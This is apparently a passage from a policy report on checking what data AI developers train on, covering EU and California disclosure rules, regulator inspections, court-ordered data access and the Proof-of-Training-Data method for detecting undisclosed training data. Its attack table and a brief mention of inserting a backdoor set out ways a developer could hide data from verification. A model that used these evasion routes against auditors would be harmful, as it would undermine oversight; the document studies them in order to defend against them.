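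OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical answer from a leading developer. OpenAI ticks "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text, names Common Crawl as its only large public dataset, and lists kinds of website, such as patent repositories and government resources, instead of domain names. It names three of its own models as sources of synthetic data and also lists unnamed "internal and third-party models". OpenAI says its measures against illegal content "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers". The word "may" makes this statement true even if OpenAI used only one of these methods on GPT-6 Astra, and arguably even if it used none.

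### Grading the summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) tried to measure how good such summaries are. They split the Commission's form into 242 separate questions, scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and gave more weight to the questions they considered important. Questions about clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness counted towards a transparency score, and questions about how easily readers could find and understand the information counted towards a usefulness score. One researcher scored each summary and a second checked the result.

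By January 2026 they had found four summaries, plus a similar document that Microsoft had posted alongside its Phi-4 model but had not labelled as the legally required summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
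| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. Bria AI did well partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the form requires very little information about licensed data. The researchers could not compare any summary with the data behind it. The section on data processing, which covers illegal content, counts for one-eighth of the total, so a developer could leave it blank and still get a B+. The study does show that small teams can complete the form without much trouble, which makes it harder for the largest companies to claim that it is too difficult.

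In March 2026 the same researchers wrote, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that leading developers still had not published a single summary. They suspected that the companies were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission could not enforce the duty. The timing of later summaries supports this suspicion. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin group that includes two of the three researchers, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries by 7 August.

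The lab's list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. It covers models from all six companies that had published none in January, and from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and ByteDance. The lab also lists 46 models without a summary that, according to its preliminary analysis, should have one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The lab gave every OpenAI and Anthropic summary it has graded a C+ or C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

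Many of the faults that the lab described in August would also stop an inspector from checking the training data. Most developers named Common Crawl but not the dated edition they used, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. None named the specific websites it had crawled. Google covered whole families of models with a single document, although it had trained them in different ways. xAI's answer on illegal content in its summary for Grok did not mention child sexual abuse material, the one category that every developer has a clear legal duty to remove.

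### Documents the Commission can demand

The AI Act also has a confidential route that would suit a compliance file better. Developers must draw up technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request, according to European Commission guidance. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including where the training data came from and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks, but they still need a public summary. A training restriction should not copy that exemption, because outsiders can retrain an open model and nobody can recall it once it is released.

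Article 91 lets the Commission demand these documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It first used its formal powers in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It reportedly sent one set of requests, about safety and security, to developers of some of the most advanced models. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test the model itself.

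An inspector enforcing a list of excluded content could use the same power to ask for the filter, the threshold and the counts. The Commission has little reason to ask for them now, because the EU has no such list.

### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces the law's list of twelve topics, which includes the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data. The only topic close to content filtering is whether the developer cleaned,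 processed or modified the data, and for what purpose.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted disclosures by the day California's law took effect, according to Mondaq. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found the OpenAI and Anthropic filings broad and general, with no details of particular datasets. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the topics by number, but under "sources and owners" it lists only "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It describes data cleaning as processing data in various ways to improve performance and accuracy.

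Even these thin documents allow one cross-check. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The explanation may be innocent. For instance, OpenAI may have counted older pages from someone else's archive. An inspector with the source inventory could check this quickly, but the public can't tell from these documents.

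Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 at the end of December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that training datasets are valuable because they are not public and that the state was unconstitutionally compelling it to speak. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He considered the summaries probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. American law protects commercial speech less strongly than political speech. He also criticised xAI for its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about trade secrets, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports.

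xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them did press California's lawyer on where the state's power to demand information would end, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must still comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for California would leave the constitutional questions open. They matter well beyond this law. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, warns that xAI's arguments would also call into question New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety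 of the most advanced models.

### Trade secrets and confidential filing

xAI's objection has some force against a full compliance file. The file would show which sources a developer values, how it cleans them and how often it repeats them, and a rival could save months of experiments by reading it. The usual reply is that the file should go to the regulator alone, as technical documentation does in the EU. Confidentiality has a second advantage for dangerous subjects, because a record of the listed documents that a filter misses would be useful to anyone hoping to extract that knowledge from the model.

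However, confidential filing might weaken the legal defence that has worked in California. Judge Bernal relied on the summaries' value to people choosing a product, and those people couldn't read a confidential file. A state would have to defend the requirement another way, perhaps as the kind of report that regulators routinely require from drug makers and banks.

Keeping the files secret also prevents outsiders from helping the regulator find faults. The AI Accountability Lab found the faults in the EU summaries because anyone could read them. The regulator could allow some outside checking by publishing a short extract from each file: the edition of the list that the developer applied, the total number of documents removed, the filter's error rates in rounded figures, and the name of the officer who signed. Rivals would learn very little from that. The regulator would also have to guard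 the complete files well, since they would show how every major developer put together its training data.

### Supervision by letter in the UK

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has questioned developers to try to improve their records. In December 2024 one of its directors wrote in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024) that the industry showed a serious lack of transparency about training data. In October 2026 the ICO reported on its supervision of ten developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. All ten had improved their data protection practices or promised to.

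*ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm TLT, lists the weaknesses that the ICO found. Some developers used vague language, such as saying that training data "may incidentally include personal data". Others could not show that they needed the personal data they processed, or had not assessed in detail whether their safeguards worked. In response, developers rewrote privacy notices, updated their legal assessments, and promised to supply evidence that their approaches to training were effective. The ICO is monitoring their progress. It left xAI and X out of the group and will investigate them instead, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*.

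The ICO relied largely on what the developers told it. This takes few resources and can get clearer documents out of ten large companies, one of them Chinese, but it can't uncover a dataset that a company chooses not to mention. The report's most useful idea concerns sensitive personal data, such as information about health or religion. The ICO considers that developers are probably processing such data, intentionally or not, unless they can demonstrate that their datasets contain none. A regulator could apply the same presumption to listed content in any corpus that includes a web crawl. A developer with poor records would then have to prove that its corpus contained no listed content, whereas under an ordinary ban the gaps in its records would make a violation harder to prove.

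### What developers volunteer

When no law requires details about filtering, developers give almost none. OpenAI's gpt-oss, the open-weight model for which it reused an existing biosecurity filter, is a good example because filtering was part of the company's case for releasing it. In the model card, the technical description published with the model, OpenAI described the filtering in one sentence, which attributed the filters to its earlier model GPT-4o. The sentence omits what the filters were designed to catch, where OpenAI set the thresholds, how many documents the filters removed and how many they missed. The AI Accountability Lab lists gpt-oss among the models with no EU summary.

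Reflection also says only that it filtered harmful content out of Beam's pretraining data, although it gives token counts for its other filters in the same report. By contrast, the researchers who removed viral proteins from a public collection published their selection rules and the exact number of sequences each rule removed. Language model developers could publish similar details about a topic filter without revealing the content it removed.

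### Why records need backing

Most people outside the company have to trust a developer's description of its training data. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, observes that copyright holders in the EU cannot inspect a training corpus, so the public summary is their only routine source of information. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare rules on data disclosure to nutrition labels and argue that policymakers have given too little weight to research on which disclosures work.

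A regulator has more power than a copyright holder, but it can still receive a compliance file that is internally consistent and false. A developer can hide a dataset by leaving it out of the inventory and every later total, so the counts still agree. It can also run the filter on one copy of the data and train on another. If it writes the file after the regulator asks for it, it can choose numbers that fit, unless it deposited a commitment to the data beforehand.

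Logs make this kind of invention harder because other systems produce them for other purposes. Training software normally records the number of steps in a run and the number of tokens in each step. A run of 1.5 million steps at 16 million tokens each uses 24 trillion tokens. If the file accounts for 23.8 trillion, the developer has to explain the other 200 billion, which is twice the size of the middle stage of training for Olmo 3. The inspector has to repeat the calculation for each stage, because a post-training set of 10,000 examples would be too small to notice in the total. Storage systems log which files the training programs opened, accounts departments keep invoices for data, and websites record visits by crawlers. A developer would have to falsify all of these records consistently, and it can't alter the ones other companies hold.

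Penalties can also deter false documentation, but only if someone is likely to discover it. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum EU fine of €600 million. If its managers put the chance of discovery at one in twenty, the expected cost is at most €30 million, which may be less than the cost of filtering the data again and retraining the model. An order to withdraw the model could be a stronger threat. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says that an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance may hurt more than a fine. California's deterrent is weaker because AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. The state would have to rely on its general law against unfair competition, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains. A developer that writes only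 what its measures "may include" avoids any penalty for false statements, because it hasn't claimed to have taken any particular measure.

The engineers who assembled the data are most likely to know about a missing dataset. Employees, contractors and others with professional ties to a developer can report violations anonymously through an AI Office tool and answer follow-up questions through its secure inbox. The AI Act also extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which forbids retaliation, to people who report breaches of the Act. Members of the public have no comparable route. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office's general complaints tool requires users to identify themselves and excludes the duties of general-purpose model developers, including the training summary.

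California's SB 53 prohibits developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law. As enacted, it covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition may not cover an engineer who prepares web data and sees a colleague copy a banned dataset back into the corpus, a contractor who writes example answers, or an employee of a data vendor. A training restriction would need its own clause to protect these workers.

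## Checking that the data shown is the data used

A developer can show an inspector a clean dataset and sell a model that it trained on a different one. Logs and invoices make this riskier for the developer, but they are better evidence of how much data a training run used than of what the data contained. So the inspector also needs evidence that connects the inspected dataset to the finished model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

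An inspector can get this evidence by repeating part of the training. Before training, the developer deposits fingerprints of its data and of the order in which it will use the data. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspector later picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and compares the result with the copy saved at the end. If the developer secretly used other data, the two should differ.

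### Depositing fingerprints

A commitment is a fingerprint that a developer deposits in advance so that any later change to the data will show. Billions of fingerprints would be awkward to deposit, so the developer can combine them in a Merkle tree. A program fingerprints each document, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint remains. The regulator needs to store only that last fingerprint. A tree for Reflection's 97 billion documents would have 37 levels, so the developer could later prove that a document belonged to the deposited set by supplying the document and 37 other fingerprints.

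The deposit should also cover the training code, the settings and the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices. The developer should then fingerprint each saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, soon after saving it. Otherwise it could invent a training history later. At about 14 bytes per parameter, including the running averages needed to resume training, 1,000 checkpoints of a model with 100 billion parameters would fill 1.4 petabytes. That is about 25 times the size of Beam's final text mixture, but a company training such a model could still afford to store it.

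A commitment shows only that the data has not changed since the deposit. The developer could still deposit one dataset and train on another, so the inspector has to test the training itself.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as a procedure that lets a developer convince an inspector which data produced a given model. The inspector must have a probability of at least 1 − δ<sub>1</sub> of accepting an honest account, and at least 1 − δ<sub>2</sub> of rejecting one that names the wrong dataset. Both δ values must be far below one half.

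The definition covers any computationally feasible deception, even one that takes more computation than the original training. Earlier research on proving who owns a model considered only cheaters who wanted to use less. Choi and colleagues do not have a procedure that provably meets their definition. Their tests catch the known attacks from that earlier research but would miss other attacks they describe.

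The developer gives the inspector a training transcript containing the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. A segment is the data used to train the model between two consecutive checkpoints.

#### A seed computed from the data

A dishonest developer might fake a transcript that survives a rerun. It could start from parameters that it had chosen to be close to those of the finished model, or it could craft or reorder training examples so that each step moved the parameters towards that model. Choi and colleagues try to prevent both tricks by computing the random seed from the data:

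s = H(H(d<sub>1</sub>) ∘ H(d<sub>2</sub>) ∘ … ∘ H(d<sub>a</sub>) ∘ s<sub>rand</sub>)

Here H is the fingerprint function, d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>a</sub> are the documents, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The developer chooses s<sub>rand</sub>, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public programs then turn s into the model's starting parameters and the reading order. Changing one character in any document produces unrelated parameters and an unrelated order, so the developer can't tailor its documents to the starting parameters, which it can't compute until the documents are final. A developer that receives data in batches can compute a new seed for each large batch.

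The argument that nobody could find a second dataset leading to the same model is partly informal, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on an assumption that sometimes fails. The seed would also expose a developer that secretly started from an older model containing banned knowledge. A company that openly builds on another developer's model can't start from random parameters, so its inspector would need the first developer's transcript too.

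#### A test based on overfitting

Reruns are expensive, so Choi and colleagues add a cheap test for every segment. A model predicts text that it has just trained on slightly better than similar text that it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. They measure the advantage for a document d as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out documents) − (loss on d)

where loss is a measure of how badly a model with parameters W predicts a text. The held-out documents are ones that the seed sets aside from training. M should jump most at the first checkpoint after the model reads d.

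To check the reading order, the inspector takes some documents from a segment and counts how many jumped by more than the median for the whole training set. If the developer lied about the order, each document has an even chance of exceeding the median, and 65 or more out of 100 would exceed it in fewer than one in 500 checks.

The same jumps can reveal that the developer skipped some of the data it declared. Suppose 10 per cent of the held-out documents have jumps below a certain threshold. If 2 per cent of the declared training documents also have jumps below it, the developer skipped at most about 2/10, or 20 per cent, of the segment.

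#### The full procedure

The inspector then works through the transcript as follows:

1. Check that the last checkpoint is the finished model.
2. Fingerprint the data, recompute the seed, and work out the reading order and the held-out documents.
3. Check that the first checkpoint has the starting parameters that the seed produces, and reject the transcript if it doesn't.
4. In every segment, use about 1 per cent of the documents to test the reading order and look for skipped data. Also check that the loss on held-out documents changes smoothly, and that the parameters moved about as far as in neighbouring segments. Mark suspicious segments for a rerun.
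5. Mark some more segments at random, in case the developer added data to every segment and none stands out.
6. Rerun the marked segments and compare the results with the reported checkpoints.

A rerun never matches exactly because hardware introduces small variations. The inspector measures the distance between the rerun's parameters and the reported ones, then divides it by the average distance the two sets of parameters moved from the start of the segment. A result below a chosen tolerance passes. Repeating the rerun several times shows how much variation is normal.

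Apart from the reruns, these tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. The inspector computes four sets of losses, each on 1 per cent of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text. The inspector could avoid sampling by repeating all the training, but Choi and colleagues note that a government doing this would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

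### The attacks they tried

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text over 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested the overfitting effect on Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose exact training data order the research group EleutherAI had published. The effect was stronger in larger models but appeared weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the parameters less.

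| Attack | What the developer does | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one training run to the end of another, which used undisclosed data | A sudden jump in the parameters, and no sign that later checkpoints learned from earlier segments |
| Interpolation | Hides that jump by blending the checkpoints on either side of it | The blended checkpoints show no overfitting to the declared data |
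| Subtraction | Skips some of the declared data | Too many declared documents without a jump in M |
| Addition | Trains on extra data without declaring it | An unusually large movement of the parameters, followed by a rerun that does not match |

They simulated subtraction by skipping 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the data. Across 20 random seeds, a test on 1 per cent of the documents consistently distinguished even 5 per cent subtraction from honest training.

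The attack that matters most for a training restriction is data addition, in which a developer declares a clean corpus but also trains on banned documents. Choi and colleagues simulated this in one training segment at a time, adding either 50 per cent more data as web text or 5 per cent more as computer code. The overfitting test didn't detect the added data, because an inspector can't test documents it doesn't know about. But the model's parameters moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, and rerunning the segment on the declared data gave parameters too far from the reported checkpoint. A developer could hide the extra movement by skipping as much declared data as it added, though the inspector might then notice the missing data.

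### How many segments to rerun

Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the developer falsified k of them. An inspector who reruns n segments at random will miss every false one with probability

C(1000 − k, n) / C(1000, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Assume that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. The inspector then needs the following number of reruns for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

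| False segments | Reruns needed | Cost as a share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 2.9% |
| 50 | 57 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 258 | 25.8% |
| 1 | 950 | 95% |

The inspector must choose which segments to rerun after the developer has deposited every checkpoint. Otherwise, the developer will cheat only in the segments it knows won't be rerun. If a developer cheats throughout its training run, the inspector can catch it with a manageable number of random reruns. If it puts all its banned data into a single segment, the inspector has to find that segment with the tests that take less compute.

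Those tests may miss a small addition. If Reflection had divided Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens into 1,000 segments, each would have contained 23.8 billion. A developer that secretly added 10,000 research articles of 10,000 tokens each to one segment would enlarge it by only 0.4 per cent, less than a tenth of the smallest addition Choi and colleagues tried. Even rerunning that segment might not reveal the articles, because the difference in results could fall within the normal variation between runs. With 100,000 shorter segments, the same articles would enlarge one segment by 42 per cent, but the developer would have to store 100 times as many checkpoints.

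Choi and colleagues suggest a less demanding way to examine a suspicious segment closely. The developer would retrain it on its own machines, saving checkpoints much more often, and the inspector would run the same tests on those checkpoints. This would also help an inspector without hardware like the developer's. The inspector would still need a reason to suspect the segment.

### What the method misses

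Choi and colleagues state that their tests would not detect a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and so can't yet detect copyright violations. For the same reason, the tests can't yet detect violations of a ban on a short list of dangerous papers. They are more useful against a developer that conceals a large amount of data, such as an extra dataset of computer code.

A developer might also edit the finished parameters slightly by hand, for instance to insert a backdoor (a hidden trigger for forbidden behaviour). Or it might temporarily use a lower learning rate than it reported. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters, so lowering it could hide the extra change caused by undisclosed data. Choi and colleagues leave open whether developers could combine such tricks without making the model worse.

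The procedure also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the rewards those answers receive, because nobody can compute a seed from answers the model has not yet produced. This is a large omission because developers use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training, including for Olmo 3. An inspector could still require a commitment to the practice problems and the programs that score the answers, but would need another way to verify the answers the model learned from.

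### Cryptographic proofs, secure hardware and compute accounting

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. In 2023, Choi and colleagues considered such methods impractically slow for whole training runs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for a smaller task, fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The developer commits to its dataset and proves that the declared training program turned a public starting model into the released one. An undeclared training step would make the proof fail, so in principle the scheme catches the small additions that reruns miss.

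Proving one training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds with passages of 2,048 tokens. The final proof was about 4 to 6 megabytes, and checking it took less than 0.2 seconds. If a developer fine-tunes on 10,000 such passages, one per step, proving the steps one after another would take between two and four days, which is reasonable for a product that a company may sell for a year. At the faster rate, proving training on 23.8 trillion tokens would take more than 6,000 years. Many machines could share the work, but pretraining changes every parameter, so each step would take much more computation to prove.

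A regulator could also ask developers to train on chips with a secure mode that signs a statement of which program ran. If that program fingerprinted every batch of data as it arrived, the regulator could compare the signed record with the deposited commitment. The signed statements would have to cover every step from the starting parameters to the finished model, because otherwise a developer could do some of the training on an ordinary machine and load the result back. Akgül and colleagues argue that secure hardware alone can't establish which data a developer used, and they would combine it with cryptographic proofs and data records.

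Compute accounting can reveal training that a developer did not report. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train on 23.8 trillion tokens. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would finish in about 41 days. If electricity and chip records show that the cluster trained for 60 days, the developer has to account for the other 19. However, even an estimate accurate to 5 per cent could miss more than a trillion undisclosed tokens, so compute accounting cannot detect a small set of banned articles.

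None of these methods is ready for the largest models. Choi and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment used less than 1/2,000 as many tokens as Beam. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommend that leading developers start pilot audits at these levels with governments and researchers.

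### What courts have let outsiders inspect

In 2024, lawyers for authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, reached an agreement to view the company's training data in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters, on a computer without internet access. Futurism described it as the first time OpenAI had let an outside party see the data. A court in that litigation later ordered OpenAI to hand over one complete dataset, called English Colang, under a sealed security protocol, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

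A suit by the writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors against Anthropic produced detailed terms for such an inspection. Both sides agreed to them in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code* (2025):

- The authors' lawyers and experts work at Anthropic's offices or another secure location it chooses, normally from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on business days. After the first visit they give five business days' notice.
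- Anthropic supplies a computer without internet access, a directory of the training data, and the programming language Python with four standard packages. The visitors can request other software five days ahead, and Anthropic can object.
- Visitors show identification, sign a log and leave their phones and cameras outside. They may take notes and record the names of files, but may not copy the data into their notes.
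- To take away an extract, they save it in a special folder. Anthropic has five business days to produce a copy or object, and a court can settle the dispute.
- Anthropic may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent unauthorised copying or recording.

These restrictions would also suit a corpus that contained dangerous material. But the terms don't provide for a comparison with earlier fingerprints or a rerun. The authors' experts could examine the files and the source code, but they had no direct way to confirm that Anthropic had trained Claude on those files.

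#### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times and OpenAI signed a similar protocol in October 2024, which classed the training data as "attorneys' eyes only". The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) limited access to material in that category mainly to outside lawyers, experts who signed an undertaking, and up to five named in-house lawyers with no role in competitive or editorial decisions.

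In a joint letter with OpenAI on 1 November 2024, the Times and the Daily News group reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They complained that OpenAI had refused some of their software and shut down searches while they were running. Their lawyers and experts had already spent 27 person-days on the inspection and found millions of their works, but they did not know how many more the data contained.

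OpenAI replied in the same letter that nobody had done this before. It had organised several hundred terabytes of text, built a powerful virtual machine (a simulated computer running on its servers) and installed hundreds of software tools. It blamed the disruptions on badly formed searches that had overwhelmed the file system. It also complained that the newspapers had asked for irrelevant software, including some that did not exist.

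On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the search results that the newspapers had stored on one of the virtual machines. Austin (2024) reports that the newspapers' team had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folder structure, and the newspapers said that without these they could not tell where OpenAI had used their articles. MediaPost reports that they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* attributes the loss to a change that the Times had requested. OpenAI says the newspapers were wrongly storing their results on a temporary drive and only needed to run the searches again.

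The larger dispute is whether the newspapers needed to do the searching at all. In September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had no tools to search the datasets efficiently, and the court ordered the parties to set up the inspection. The News Plaintiffs (2026), now including other publishers, asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI for that statement. They allege that OpenAI had already searched its data for their content several times, and that this came out only when the court made an OpenAI witness testify again in April 2026. They also wrote that the authors suing OpenAI planned a separate motion over its alleged destruction of data related to books.

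An OpenAI spokesperson called the newspapers' allegations "blatantly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid as newspapers say ChatGPT was trained on stolen news* (2026). Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the judge to reject the sanctions and denied misrepresenting its ability to search.

### Powers for a statutory inspector

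The law should specify in advance which data the developer must show, along with the other terms of access, so that a regulator does not have to negotiate for months before each inspection. OpenAI offered the newspapers only the pretraining data that it could locate "after a reasonable search". An inspector needs every dataset in the compliance file's inventory, from every stage of training, and the code that loaded it.

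The developer should also have to prepare a searchable index and disclose any search tools it already has, along with the results of earlier searches for listed content. This would save the inspector weeks. The inspector can test the index by searching for passages known to be in the corpus, such as extracts from a dated edition of Common Crawl that the developer used. A company officer should sign any statement that a search is impossible, and a false statement should carry the same penalties as a false compliance file.

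Whoever was to blame for the erasure at OpenAI, the newspapers had stored their work on a machine their opponent controlled. An inspector should save its results to the regulator's own encrypted storage, even if that storage must stay in the developer's building. The inspector should also be allowed to install its own software after a security check, because a developer that can veto a search tool can partly control what the inspector finds.

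Five business days' notice might be enough for a developer to replace a folder. This is less of a problem if the developer has deposited commitments, because the inspector can fingerprint the files on arrival and compare the result with the deposited string. A computer that reads one gigabyte a second would read the 55 terabytes of Beam's final text mixture in about 15 hours, and several computers could share the work.

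Reruns require more secrecy than searches, since the inspector needs the model's parameters as well as the data. Choi and colleagues suggest running the verification on a cluster that both sides trust and that is disconnected from outside networks. The developer would disclose only fingerprints beforehand and bring the full data and checkpoints to the cluster for the test. A regulator could start by requiring this for fine-tuning, where the datasets are small enough to rerun the training in full.

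The duty to preserve data should begin when the developer first collects it. A court usually orders a company to keep evidence only after someone has sued, and by then the company may have routinely deleted the dataset. After that, a deposited fingerprint would prove that the dataset had existed but not what it contained.

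## Inspecting a random sample of the data

Once an inspector has evidence that the corpus on the developer's computers is the one that trained the model, someone has to check its contents. Skladany proposes that developers disclose a random sample. A few thousand random documents can reveal that a developer never ran its filter, or that it kept a very large banned website. But if a corpus of billions of documents contains only a few hundred banned articles, a sample that size will almost never include one. To find those, the inspector has to search the corpus by computer.

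### Drawing and reading the sample

The inspector must first decide what counts as one item. If the items are whole documents, a 300-page textbook and a two-line forum post have the same chance of selection, and the textbook may take a reader all day. It is often better to pick random positions in the training text and read a passage of perhaps 500 tokens around each. This method gives more weight to long documents and to documents the developer repeated, so it suits a law that caps the number of listed tokens. Readers should be able to open the rest of the document when a passage makes no sense alone. In an image dataset, an item is an image with its caption.

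The developer must not draw the sample, because it could keep drawing in private until it got one with no listed content. If listed content makes up 0.1 per cent of a corpus, a random sample of 4,000 items has only a 1.8 per cent chance of containing none of it, but a developer that kept redrawing would get such a sample after about 55 attempts on average. The developer should therefore deposit a commitment to a numbered list of all items before the regulator generates the random numbers that select the sample.

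A simple random sample would come almost entirely from the web crawl. In stratified sampling, the inspector divides the corpus into groups, here the sources in the compliance file's inventory, and draws a minimum number of items from each. If listed content makes up 1 per cent of a source, 300 items from that source will include some of it 95 per cent of the time. An inventory of 50 sources would require 15,000 items. This protects against a banned dataset hidden in post-training, where a set of 10,000 examples would hardly ever appear in a simple sample of billions. To estimate the prevalence in the whole corpus, the inspector weights each source by its size:

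p = W<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + … + W<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub>

Here W<sub>1</sub> is the first source's share of the corpus and p<sub>1</sub> is the prevalence in the sample from that source.

Two people then read each item separately. Neither should know where it came from, how the developer's filter scored it or what the other reader decided. The regulator should mix in some documents it knows are listed, to measure how many the readers miss. A third reader can settle disagreements, but the original verdicts should stay on record so that the regulator can measure the first two readers' agreement with Cohen's kappa. At three minutes per reading, 4,000 items would take the two readers 400 hours in total.

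Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that volunteers could classify random pieces of training data, as volunteers classified galaxies for the Galaxy Zoo project. That might work for data on behavioural economics, but a regulator could not reasonably send volunteers the pathogen data it wants to keep out of circulation.

An AI model could replace one of the readers if the regulator tested it first. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes how much work such a test can take. It compared an AI judge with six human reviewers on whether to accept or reject short comments that another model had written about training documents. After about 50 revisions of the judge's instructions, agreement (Cohen's kappa) had risen from 0.37 to 0.55, though running the same instructions again could change it by about 0.13. A regulator would need to make the same comparison, although deciding whether a document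 is listed is a different task.

### How much a clean sample proves

Let p be the prevalence of listed content and n the number of items in the sample. Each random item has a probability of 1 − p of being harmless, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of drawing at least one listed item is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The formula assumes that the corpus is much larger than the sample and that readers recognise every listed item.

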